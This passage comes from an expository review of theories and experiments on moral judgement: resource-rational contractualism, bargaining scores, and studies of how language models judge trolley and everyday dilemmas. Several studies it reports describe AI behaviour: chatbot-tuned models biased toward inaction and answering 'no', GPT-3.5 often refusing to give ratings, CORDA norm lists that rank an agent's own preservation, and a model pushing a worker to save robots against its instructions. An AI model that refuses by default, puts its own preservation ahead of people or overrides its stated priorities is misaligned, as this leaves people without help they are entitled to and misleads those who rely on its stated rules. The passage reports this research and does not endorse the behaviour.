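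Participants were therefore considering this neighbour's likely answer, not just a typical owner's. That supports virtual bargaining but fits Scanlon's test less well. If a refusal really is unreasonable, it doesn't count under Scanlon's test, so the unreasonable neighbour should be no more able to block the deal than the reasonable one. Participants instead seem to have treated his probable refusal as a reason to leave his house alone.

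Scanlon could reply that the refusal is reasonable. People have good reason to want control over their own homes, so they could reasonably reject a principle that let strangers paint their houses for a high enough price. "Unreasonable" in the story would then describe a difficult person rather than a bad objection. The study measured the effect of predicted consent, which is a psychological matter and doesn't require a theory of good reasons.

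### Agreement as the ideal, rules as shortcuts

Imagining a negotiation takes effort, and holding a real one takes more. Resource-rational contractualism accounts for this effort. A resource-rational thinker chooses how to think by weighing each method's expected accuracy against the time and effort it takes. Levine and colleagues propose that the ideal moral judgement is the one everyone affected would reach if they actually negotiated the case, and that people approximate it in two ways.

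People can save effort on the process of reaching an agreement. Instead of talking, they can simulate the negotiation, which Levine and colleagues call model-based, or generalise from past agreements, which Levine and colleagues call model-free. People can also save effort on the terms by agreeing on a standard that covers many cases. For example, instead of negotiating every evening about who washes up, two flatmates could adopt a standard based on welfare, such as "whoever is less tired does it", or one based on actions, such as "whoever cooked doesn't wash up".

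Levine and colleagues argue that welfare calculations are approximations to agreement, whereas earlier theories often treat moral rules as approximations to maximising welfare that take less computation. They illustrate the difference by dividing ten tokens between two people. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would not agree to it. Nash's solution gives each person five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second. The total is only $15, but the product of the gains is 50, the highest possible.

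The theory is attractive because it explains how one person can follow a rule, add up consequences and negotiate without having three unrelated moralities. It also explains why people revise their rules when circumstances change. Levine and colleagues do not apply it to the condemnation of victimless acts, to virtues such as courage that need not affect others, or to the felt duty to provide for one's children, which they attribute to evolution. They leave coercion to future work.

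Levine and colleagues also acknowledge that bargaining can favour exploitation. Suppose an employer and a worker can make $100 together. If neither can get anything elsewhere, Nash's solution gives them $50 each. If the employer could make $60 without this worker, the solution maximises x × (40 − x), where *x* is the wage, and the worker gets $20. Many people would call this unjust even though both sides gain. If agreement is the ideal that moral judgement approximates, those people have either misjudged the case or are using some other standard. Levine and colleagues suggest that such intuitions might come from broad standards, stored and applied to everyone, but they regard the case as a limit of the theory.

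### Do higher stakes change the method?

A theory that counts rules, welfare sums and bargains as approximations could accommodate almost any verdict unless it predicts which method people will use. The prediction is that they choose more effortful methods when more is at stake. To illustrate, suppose a rule secures 80% of the possible benefit at a cost of 1, and a simulated bargain secures 95% at a cost of 10. If *S* is the benefit at stake, the bargain is worth the effort when:

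0.95 × S − 10 > 0.80 × S − 1

This holds when *S* is greater than 60. A thinker could check whether the rule is good enough in this case by working out the answer with and without it and comparing the two, but that would take more effort than skipping the rule altogether. Levine and colleagues suggest that an unusual situation may be the signal to start bargaining.

Wu, Ren and colleagues, in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, tested the effect of stakes on 200 people, 50 per condition. In one story, ten patients are waiting for a doctor, and the sickest is not first in line. Their symptoms range from mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and from moderate to severe in the high-stakes version. In the other story, a stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint the front doors of ten neighbours. Participants rated both keeping and breaking the rule from 1 (very unacceptable)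 to 7 (very acceptable). Wu and colleagues also asked three language models the same questions, including GPT-4. These models are now several generations old.

| Action | People, low stakes | People, high stakes | GPT-4, low stakes | GPT-4, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient first | 5.6 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
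| Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

People became more willing to break both rules when the stakes rose. At the higher price, more of them also thought that Hank should give the neighbours half the money, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of bargaining. GPT-4's ratings moved in the same direction, but when asked whom the doctor should treat first, it always named the first patient. GPT-3.5 often refused to give a rating, and its answers showed no significant effect of stakes. Mixtral-8x7B's answers favoured breaking the triage rule whatever the stakes, but favoured painting the doors more when the price rose.

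The human results fit the theory, but they do not show that anyone switched methods. Someone who always bargains would also find painting more acceptable at $500,000 a door than at $5,000, because there is more money to share. In the earlier property study, Levine and colleagues used the size of the offer to predict the outcome of the bargain itself. Similarly, someone who always weighs consequences might think it more urgent to help a severely ill patient than a moderately ill one, even though Wu and colleagues kept the gap in severity constant. A deontologist who lets bad enough consequences override a rule would show the same shift.

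A better test would measure effort. If higher stakes make people think harder, they should take longer or ask for more information, and time pressure should make them go back to using the rule. Wu and colleagues recommend such tests. The prediction is less clear for language models, because it is not obvious that a model would save effort as a tired person does. An engineer could make it use the most accurate method every time.

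### What a rule costs

Rules usually take little effort to apply. A doctor who follows "first come, first served" only has to know who arrived first. A doctor who wants the best order for ten patients, each deteriorating at a different rate, has 3,628,800 orders to choose from, although there are shortcuts. Bargaining also becomes harder as more people take part. Ten neighbours can form 1,013 groups of two or more, any of which might prefer a deal of its own. This difficulty doesn't arise in Wu and colleagues' story, because the doors are all alike and participants can let one imaginary neighbour stand for ten.

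A rule can still be hard to apply. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* finds that deontology and virtue ethics, like consequentialism, mostly pose problems that are intractable in general. One example is checking long plans against the doctrine of double effect. Even a simple ban on theft requires someone to recognise which acts are thefts, and taking a colleague's coffee may or may not be one, depending on whether the colleague would agree to it.

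Someone also has to acquire the knowledge that goes into a rule. Awad and colleagues discuss the rule "no vehicles in the park", which on a plain reading keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs but may let in drones. A rule-maker who wanted to anticipate every exception would have to consider many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the vehicle is responding to an emergency, produce 1,024 combinations. A shorter rule is easier to write but gives more wrong answers.

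Whether a rule saves effort overall therefore depends on how often people use it. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of effort to work out a good rule, 1 unit to apply it, and 21 units to judge a case from scratch. The rule saves 20 units each time, so it recovers the initial effort after 50 cases. If circumstances change so quickly that the rule needs replacing after 40 cases, judging each case from scratch takes less effort. Millions of people can share the effort of working out a rule about waiting in line, but nobody would work one out for strangers who pay to have doors painted.

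Most experiments measure only the last part of this effort. Participants have already learned from their parents, schools and laws that they should not damage other people's property, so applying the rule takes them very little effort. A child or a newly built machine would first have to learn it, and might find it easier to ask the neighbour.

The Bounded Morality framework of Kanwal and colleagues suggests a more careful version of the premise, that a rule helps when it reduces the number of beings a thinker has to consider or the interactions they have to follow. "First come, first served" is obviously a shortcut because it lets the doctor ignore how the patients' needs interact. "Do whatever would be harmless if everyone did it" is also a general standard, but it is not obviously a shortcut because it requires the thinker to consider more people.

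### Proposals for AI

The theory drew 27 commentaries, published in June 2026. Their subjects include beings who cannot bargain, such as animals and future generations, and deals that both parties accept but outsiders disapprove of. According to one, moral cognition is contractualist but does not work by simulating a bargain. Levine, Chater and colleagues reply in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, where they use the commentaries to revise the theory and clarify its limits.

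Another commentary proposes aligning AI systems with a modified version of the theory, which would identify principles for them to follow and let them reason efficiently about particular cases. The modified version centres on impartial deliberation. This is a large change, because the original ideal depends on what each party could get by walking away. An AI system that simulated ordinary bargains would recommend the $20 wage in the earlier example, and would give animals and future people only what present bargainers chose to give them. Impartial deliberation could correct for this, but the system's designers would have to specify what impartiality requires, and could no longer justify its verdicts just by pointing to what people would in fact agree to.

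The saving in effort is still useful. A system that handles thousands of routine requests could follow standards for most of them and work out the interests of everyone involved when a request is unusual or dangerous. It would need a reliable way to recognise those requests, just as people must when deciding whether a rule is good enough.

### Giving an objection a score

To calculate an impartial agreement, a programmer might replace "Could anyone reasonably reject this?" with a score. Nash's product is a poor candidate. It ignores how much one person's gains matter compared with another's, because multiplying all of one person's values by the same number does not change the solution. In the division of ten tokens, each person would still get five if a token were worth $1 to the first and $1,000 to the second, who needs the money for medicine. Scanlon's test depends on exactly this comparison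 of burdens, and the second person seems to have a reasonable objection to the equal split. (Levine and colleagues write that Nash's solution gives more to someone who needs more to get the same benefit. That can be true when the other person soon has enough, but it is false in their own example.)

Adding up burdens allows comparison but creates another problem, which Scanlon illustrates with an accident at a television station. A technician, Jones, is trapped under equipment and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. If his suffering counts as 1,000 and each viewer's disappointment as 0.001, the disappointment of ten million viewers adds up to 10,000, so a program that minimises the total would leave him there until the match is over. Scanlon thinks Jones should be rescued at once, because no single viewer has an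 objection nearly as strong as his.

Bargaining from the existing situation gives no better result. A rescue would leave the viewers worse off, so they would agree to it only if Jones could compensate them.

A score closer to Scanlon's view selects the option that minimizes the largest burden on any one person. It favors rescuing Jones, however many viewers there are, because 0.001 is less than 1,000. In Switch it produces a tie, because the largest burden on any individual is death whatever the bystander does. Scanlon allows the number of people affected to break such ties, which would permit diverting the trolley, but would also permit pushing the man in Footbridge.

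Hiding people's positions from them does not distinguish Switch from Footbridge either. John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles without knowing which place in society they will occupy. If six people are each equally likely to be in any of the six positions, each survives with probability 5/6 if the policy is to sacrifice the one and 1/6 if it is to refuse. If they care only about surviving, they would all agree to the sacrifice in both cases.

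To forbid the push, a contractualist has to give the man on the bridge an objection that the man on the side track lacks, such as a claim not to have his body used without his consent. A programmer could record this as an extra burden. But if the score compares only individual burdens, even a tiny addition makes his objection stronger than anyone else's, and the program would forbid pushing him even to save a million people. If enough lives can outweigh the addition, the programmer has to decide how many, which brings back the penalty for intentional killing. In either case, the score records a judgement that the man's objection is reasonable without explaining why.

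## Language models as learned models of moral judgement

Anyone can ask a language model whether Hank may paint his neighbour's door for money. They don't first have to write a rule, list the causes or estimate what the neighbour would accept. They can also get answers from the same model about a forged signature or a secret that a friend wants kept.

A language model estimates how likely each possible next piece of text, or token, is. When the model is given a story and a question, its verdict depends on the probabilities it assigns to "permissible" and "not permissible". It computes those probabilities using billions of numerical weights. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts text from books and websites well, then adjust them again to favour the kinds of answers they want from a chatbot. The trained model maps described situations to verdicts. This mapping belongs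 at Marr's top level, but nobody has written it down.

It is less clear whose judgements the mapping represents. Delphi, an earlier language model, had a definite target because its developers trained it on crowdsourced moral judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the objections that the people who supplied these judgements came from a narrow range of backgrounds, and that the developers presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgement instead of a summary of those people's answers. A chatbot's verdict might reflect the ordinary opinions or the philosophers' arguments in its training text, or a company's views on how a chatbot should behave, which the second round of training adds.

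### The same verdicts from different processes

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five models available in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. The leading developers have since released newer ones. With reasoning switched off, the models accepted the three main trolley cases in the same order as people do:

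| | Models that called the sacrifice permissible | People who chose it on Awad and colleagues' website |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 5 of 5 | 81% |
| Loop | 3 of 5 | 72% |
| Footbridge | 1 of 5 | 51% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 permitted only Switch, as double effect does. DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 also permitted Loop, as triple effect does, and Gemini permitted all three cases. These matches do not show that any model applied a doctrine. A model might infer that the man's body stops the trolley and reject the action because it uses him as a means. But it might equally reproduce a verdict from the many textbooks and blogs that discuss these cases, which Madur thinks are almost certainly in the training data of all five models.

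A language model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call the "facsimile problem". Their co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They recommend tests that use unfamiliar cases and vary both relevant and irrelevant details (UAB Reporter, 2026). For example, lying to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but whether it happens on a Monday makes no difference.

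Trolley cases allow a similar test. A model that applied strict double effect would forbid dropping the man through a trapdoor as firmly as pushing him, whereas one that reproduced people's answers would accept the trapdoor much more often. Either result would narrow down the mapping but leave open how the network computes it. *A moral Turing test* reports that GPT-3.5, a much older model, departed from utilitarian answers when the framing of a dilemma changed, as people do and possibly more strongly. The model could have learned that pattern from human writing without anything like the emotional reaction that Greene uses to explain it in people.

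Most evaluations cannot detect such differences. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, while only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Madur used the setting to compare each model with itself. Each one answered every scenario three times in each mode, giving a verdict and choosing one of six labels for the ethical theory behind it. Madur then compared the majority answers:

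| Model | Verdict changed | Named theory changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Madur concludes that reasoning changes the theory a model gives as its rationale more often than it changes the verdict. Random variation may explain at least part of this difference, because a verdict has only two possible values and the theory has six. Within a single mode, a model's three answers disagreed about the verdict in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and about the theory in 4 to 22. With only three samples per mode, some of the changes in the table are probably noise.

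With reasoning off, the models disagreed on 21 scenarios. When Madur switched reasoning on, the average number of pairs of models that agreed on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur acknowledges that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Some increase was also likely even if reasoning had no effect, because Madur had selected these scenarios for their disagreement. On the other 79 scenarios, all the models had agreed with reasoning off, so agreement could only fall, and it fell in four.

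The labels also don't reliably indicate the models' reasons. GPT-5.5 labelled its verdict on Switch utilitarian, but its explanation included the point that the worker "is not being used as a means" in the way he is in other trolley cases, which is irrelevant to a utilitarian. Madur asked whether the bystander *should* pull the lever in Switch, but the recorded verdict was "permissible", so the experiment cannot show whether the models distinguish what is permitted from what is required.

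### Reasoning mode and dual-process theory

Turning on a language model's reasoning mode does not switch it from an intuitive process to a separate deliberative one, as Greene's theory would require. The same weights produce the answers in both modes, and in reasoning mode the model has more text to work from. The answer without reasoning may already reflect deliberation, because the training text includes careful arguments by philosophers. Even with reasoning on, the model may begin with the quick verdict and defend it.

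The amount of deliberation the setting produces also varies between models. Claude's 33 tokens amount to a sentence or two, and Qwen3.5's 2,639 to several pages. Madur could not turn Gemini's reasoning off completely, so for that model compared minimal reasoning with a little more.

Under Greene's original theory, more deliberation should make judgements more utilitarian. DeepSeek's utilitarian labels rose from 43% to 48% and GPT-5.5's from 30% to 34%, but GPT-5.5's deontological labels rose too, and neither model's shift was statistically significant. Even a large shift would have been evidence of how developers had trained that model, not of what happens when a person deliberates about the footbridge dilemma.

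### CORDA's ordered norms

Another way to study a model's priorities is to tell it what they should be. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, gave ten models 90 dilemmas, with and without instructions to follow an ordered list of norms. They published the results in August 2026, but the models were small to medium-sized, with 4 to 26 billion parameters, and some were much older. The lists, called morality chains, come from *MoralityGym* (2026), which used them to evaluate agents that act over a sequence of steps. There are four:

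- *Utility*: minimise harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots.
- *Utility + Agent Harm*: the same, with the agent's own preservation inserted between animals and robots.
- *Dual-Process*: avoid direct personal harm to humans, then minimise total harm to humans, and repeat both steps for animals and then robots.
- *Dual-Process + Agent Harm*: the same, with the agent's own preservation inserted just before minimising harm to robots.

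The Dual-Process chain, named after Greene's theory, ranks a prohibition above a calculation, much as ACORDA filters out forbidden killings before it counts deaths. The chain does not contain two processes, and Greene's theory does not imply that the prohibition always overrides the calculation.

To score a model, Singh and colleagues give each norm more weight than all the norms below it combined. In the simplest version, two norms have weights of 2 and 1. Without instructions, nine of the ten models scored highest on the Dual-Process chain. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a default preference for avoiding direct harm over reducing total harm. But they warn that scores on different chains are not comparable, and they compare such scores to reach this interpretation.

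Suppose a model tosses a coin in Switch, and the norm of minimising harm gives 1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for leaving it. The model's Utility score is 0.5. Neither option involves direct personal harm, so the model satisfies the first Dual-Process norm whatever it does, and its score on that chain is:

(2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 3 = 0.83

By this measure, the coin has a preference for avoiding direct harm.

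Comparing the models' choices in different dilemmas gives better evidence. All ten pulled the lever in Switch in more than 90% of runs. Nine did not push the man in Footbridge more than half the time, even when instructed to rank harm to humans only by the total. They also resisted throwing someone out of a lifeboat or killing a patient for organs.

The models also did worse on quantitative norms, such as minimising the number of humans harmed, than on simple prohibitions. With instructions, most scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on the Dual-Process chain but between 0.72 and 0.93 on Utility. Singh and colleagues suggest that models recognise moral red lines more easily than they compare harms, but the models had no trouble comparing five deaths with one in Switch. A model that can compare harms but refuses to push someone also gets a low score on the quantitative norm. Under the Dual-Process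 chain, even a perfectly obedient model must fail that norm in Footbridge, because the norm ranked above it forbids pushing.

Some failures look like bad reasoning. Command-R 7B had instructions to put avoiding harm to humans first, but chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, on the grounds that the robots could help with future rescues. Across the ten models, between 14% and 27% of choices were wrong both with and without instructions.

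### Biases towards inaction and "no"

A language model that will not push the man may be avoiding direct harm or just favouring inaction. The CNI model's third parameter addresses this ambiguity in people. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), and are now several generations old. In realistic moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

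Unlike people, most of the models also had a bias towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases reappeared in two further studies, one of which used everyday conflicts from Reddit. A bias towards "no" could produce contradictions about permissibility. If a model answers "no" to both "May I report my colleague?" and "May I refrain from reporting my colleague?", then neither option is permissible, which standard deontic logic rules out.

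To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did a third version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Fine-tuning a model as a chatbot can therefore make it a less accurate model of human judgement.

### Changing the context or the wording

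Matching people's verdicts on a fixed set of cases also does not guarantee that a model will change its verdict when people change theirs. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, the newest from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and changed one feature at a time. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims members of the agent's family.

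Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on models but the smallest effect on people in a survey of 132 (8 points). Making the victims family members had the largest effect on people (12 points). Turning on reasoning changed the models' results only slightly.

GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, while the older OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed on only 35%. But OpenHermes's judgements shifted more like people's when the changes to the dilemmas involved benefits or suffering. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so many of the correlations between people's shifts and the models' could be due to chance. Still, a model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas is an unreliable guide to whether its judgements shift as theirs do.

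A change of wording alone should not affect the verdict. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three small models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. They asked three versions of each question, translated the answers into modal logic and looked for contradictions. In the worst case, 78% of answer pairs conflicted. But the versions introduced slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may have been justified. The larger and newer models that Madur tested gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs.

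### Stated reasons and chosen actions

People who cannot justify a moral verdict often say so, whereas language models nearly always produce a justification, which tends to sound impressive. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used other language models to classify the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The two highest stages, which appeal to abstract principles, accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% among people.

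The models' justifications generally fitted their chosen actions, but some models combined high-stage arguments with actions that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages. This mismatch was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. It is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. A person can have reasons at any stage for stealing a drug for a dying spouse, or for not stealing it. The robot rescue in CORDA is a clearer mismatch, since the stated priority rules out the chosen action.

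Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, examined the steps that lead to a verdict. They had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason in four steps, and used another model to divide 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time. But the theory with the highest average score at a step typically received fewer than 30 points, so a small shift in points could change which theory led. In the third step, they also asked the models for multiple perspectives, which encourages a change.

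Using several theories is not necessarily a fault. In a related experiment, restricting six OpenAI models to one theory reduced their accuracy on moral benchmarks from 61% to 53%. A person may also think about both duties and consequences before deciding. But the written steps may not be the process that produced the verdict, so a modeller could not identify the rule from even a perfectly consistent argument.

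### Coverage without a rule

Language models still cover far more cases than hand-written programs. An engineer has to build a new HERA model for every case, while a language model can judge a quarrel between flatmates as readily as a runaway trolley case. It is less certain how well language models would perform outside experiments. Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all evaluations use prepared cases that already highlight the morally relevant features. Only one gave the model a raw stream of information and required it to find those features itself.

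Someone who objects to HERA's ban on vaccination by needle can trace it to the condition on harmful means, change that condition and work out which other verdicts will change. A language model has no such condition to edit. Its developers can retrain it and test it on thousands of cases, but they cannot derive its verdict on a new case. Sauter and Schirmer did find a pattern in models' internal activity that let them increase or decrease the models' sensitivity to context. This gives some control over a general tendency, but it does not provide a principle whose exceptions someone could check.

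Wide coverage may be worth this loss when the goal is to predict what people will say about everyday cases, but it is not when the goal is to state a moral theory exactly. An artificial agent that makes important decisions needs both wide coverage and exactness.

### Hybrids

Some researchers therefore use a language model to describe the case and a separate, readable system to judge it. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) took this approach with COMETH, presented in *Morality is Contextual*. They asked 101 people whether they would blame, support or stay neutral about actions in 300 scenarios. COMETH groups scenarios with similar answers into "contexts", uses a language model to list yes-or-no features, and learns how strongly each feature points to each context.

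In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The scenario's features include "armed attacker", "rural barn" and "late at night". Their weights give the five contexts scores of 1.02, 0.44, −0.27, 0.74 and −1.69, which the softmax rule converts into a 38% probability for the first context. In that context, 59% of answers supported the action, so COMETH predicts support, which is also what most participants answered.

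COMETH matched the majority in about 60% of scenarios, compared with 30% when the same small and medium-sized models answered directly. This comparison makes COMETH look better than it is, because random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. COMETH's weights can be inspected, but they are not moral principles. A positive weight for "rural barn" would mean that barns help to predict approval, without implying that they help to justify a shooting.

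Other hybrids do use formal rules. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), a language model translates ethical cases into deontic logic, and a program then checks the inferences. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) applies a similar division to agents. In its example, a patient tells a therapy chatbot that they plan to harm themselves and asks it not to intervene. The chatbot has a reason to report the danger and a reason to respect the patient's wish. The symbolic part returns both options as permissible, another part chooses between them, and a formal guard checks the specific action, such as calling a particular number. GRACE keeps permissibility separate from choice, as ACORDA's two stages do. For reporting to be *required*, someone has to give the reason for reporting priority over the patient's wish.

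When a language model translates a moral dilemma into formal constraints, a solver program can check only whether those constraints are consistent with each other. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), Gemma-4 31B extracts dilemmas from text and writes the competing duties as constraints for a solver. The prompt instructs the model to make the duties mutually exclusive when possible, for instance by asserting X for one and not-X for the other. The solver can confirm that X and not-X conflict, but this doesn't show that the duties in the story did.

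Small errors can also make many descriptions wrong. A language model that performed each of Mikhail's five steps correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole description right only 77% of the time. In Footbridge, it would have to list the collision as a harm, since HERA permits the push if the only harm listed is the man's death. The advantage of a hybrid is that a person can check the description and add the collision if it is missing, before the program gives its verdict.
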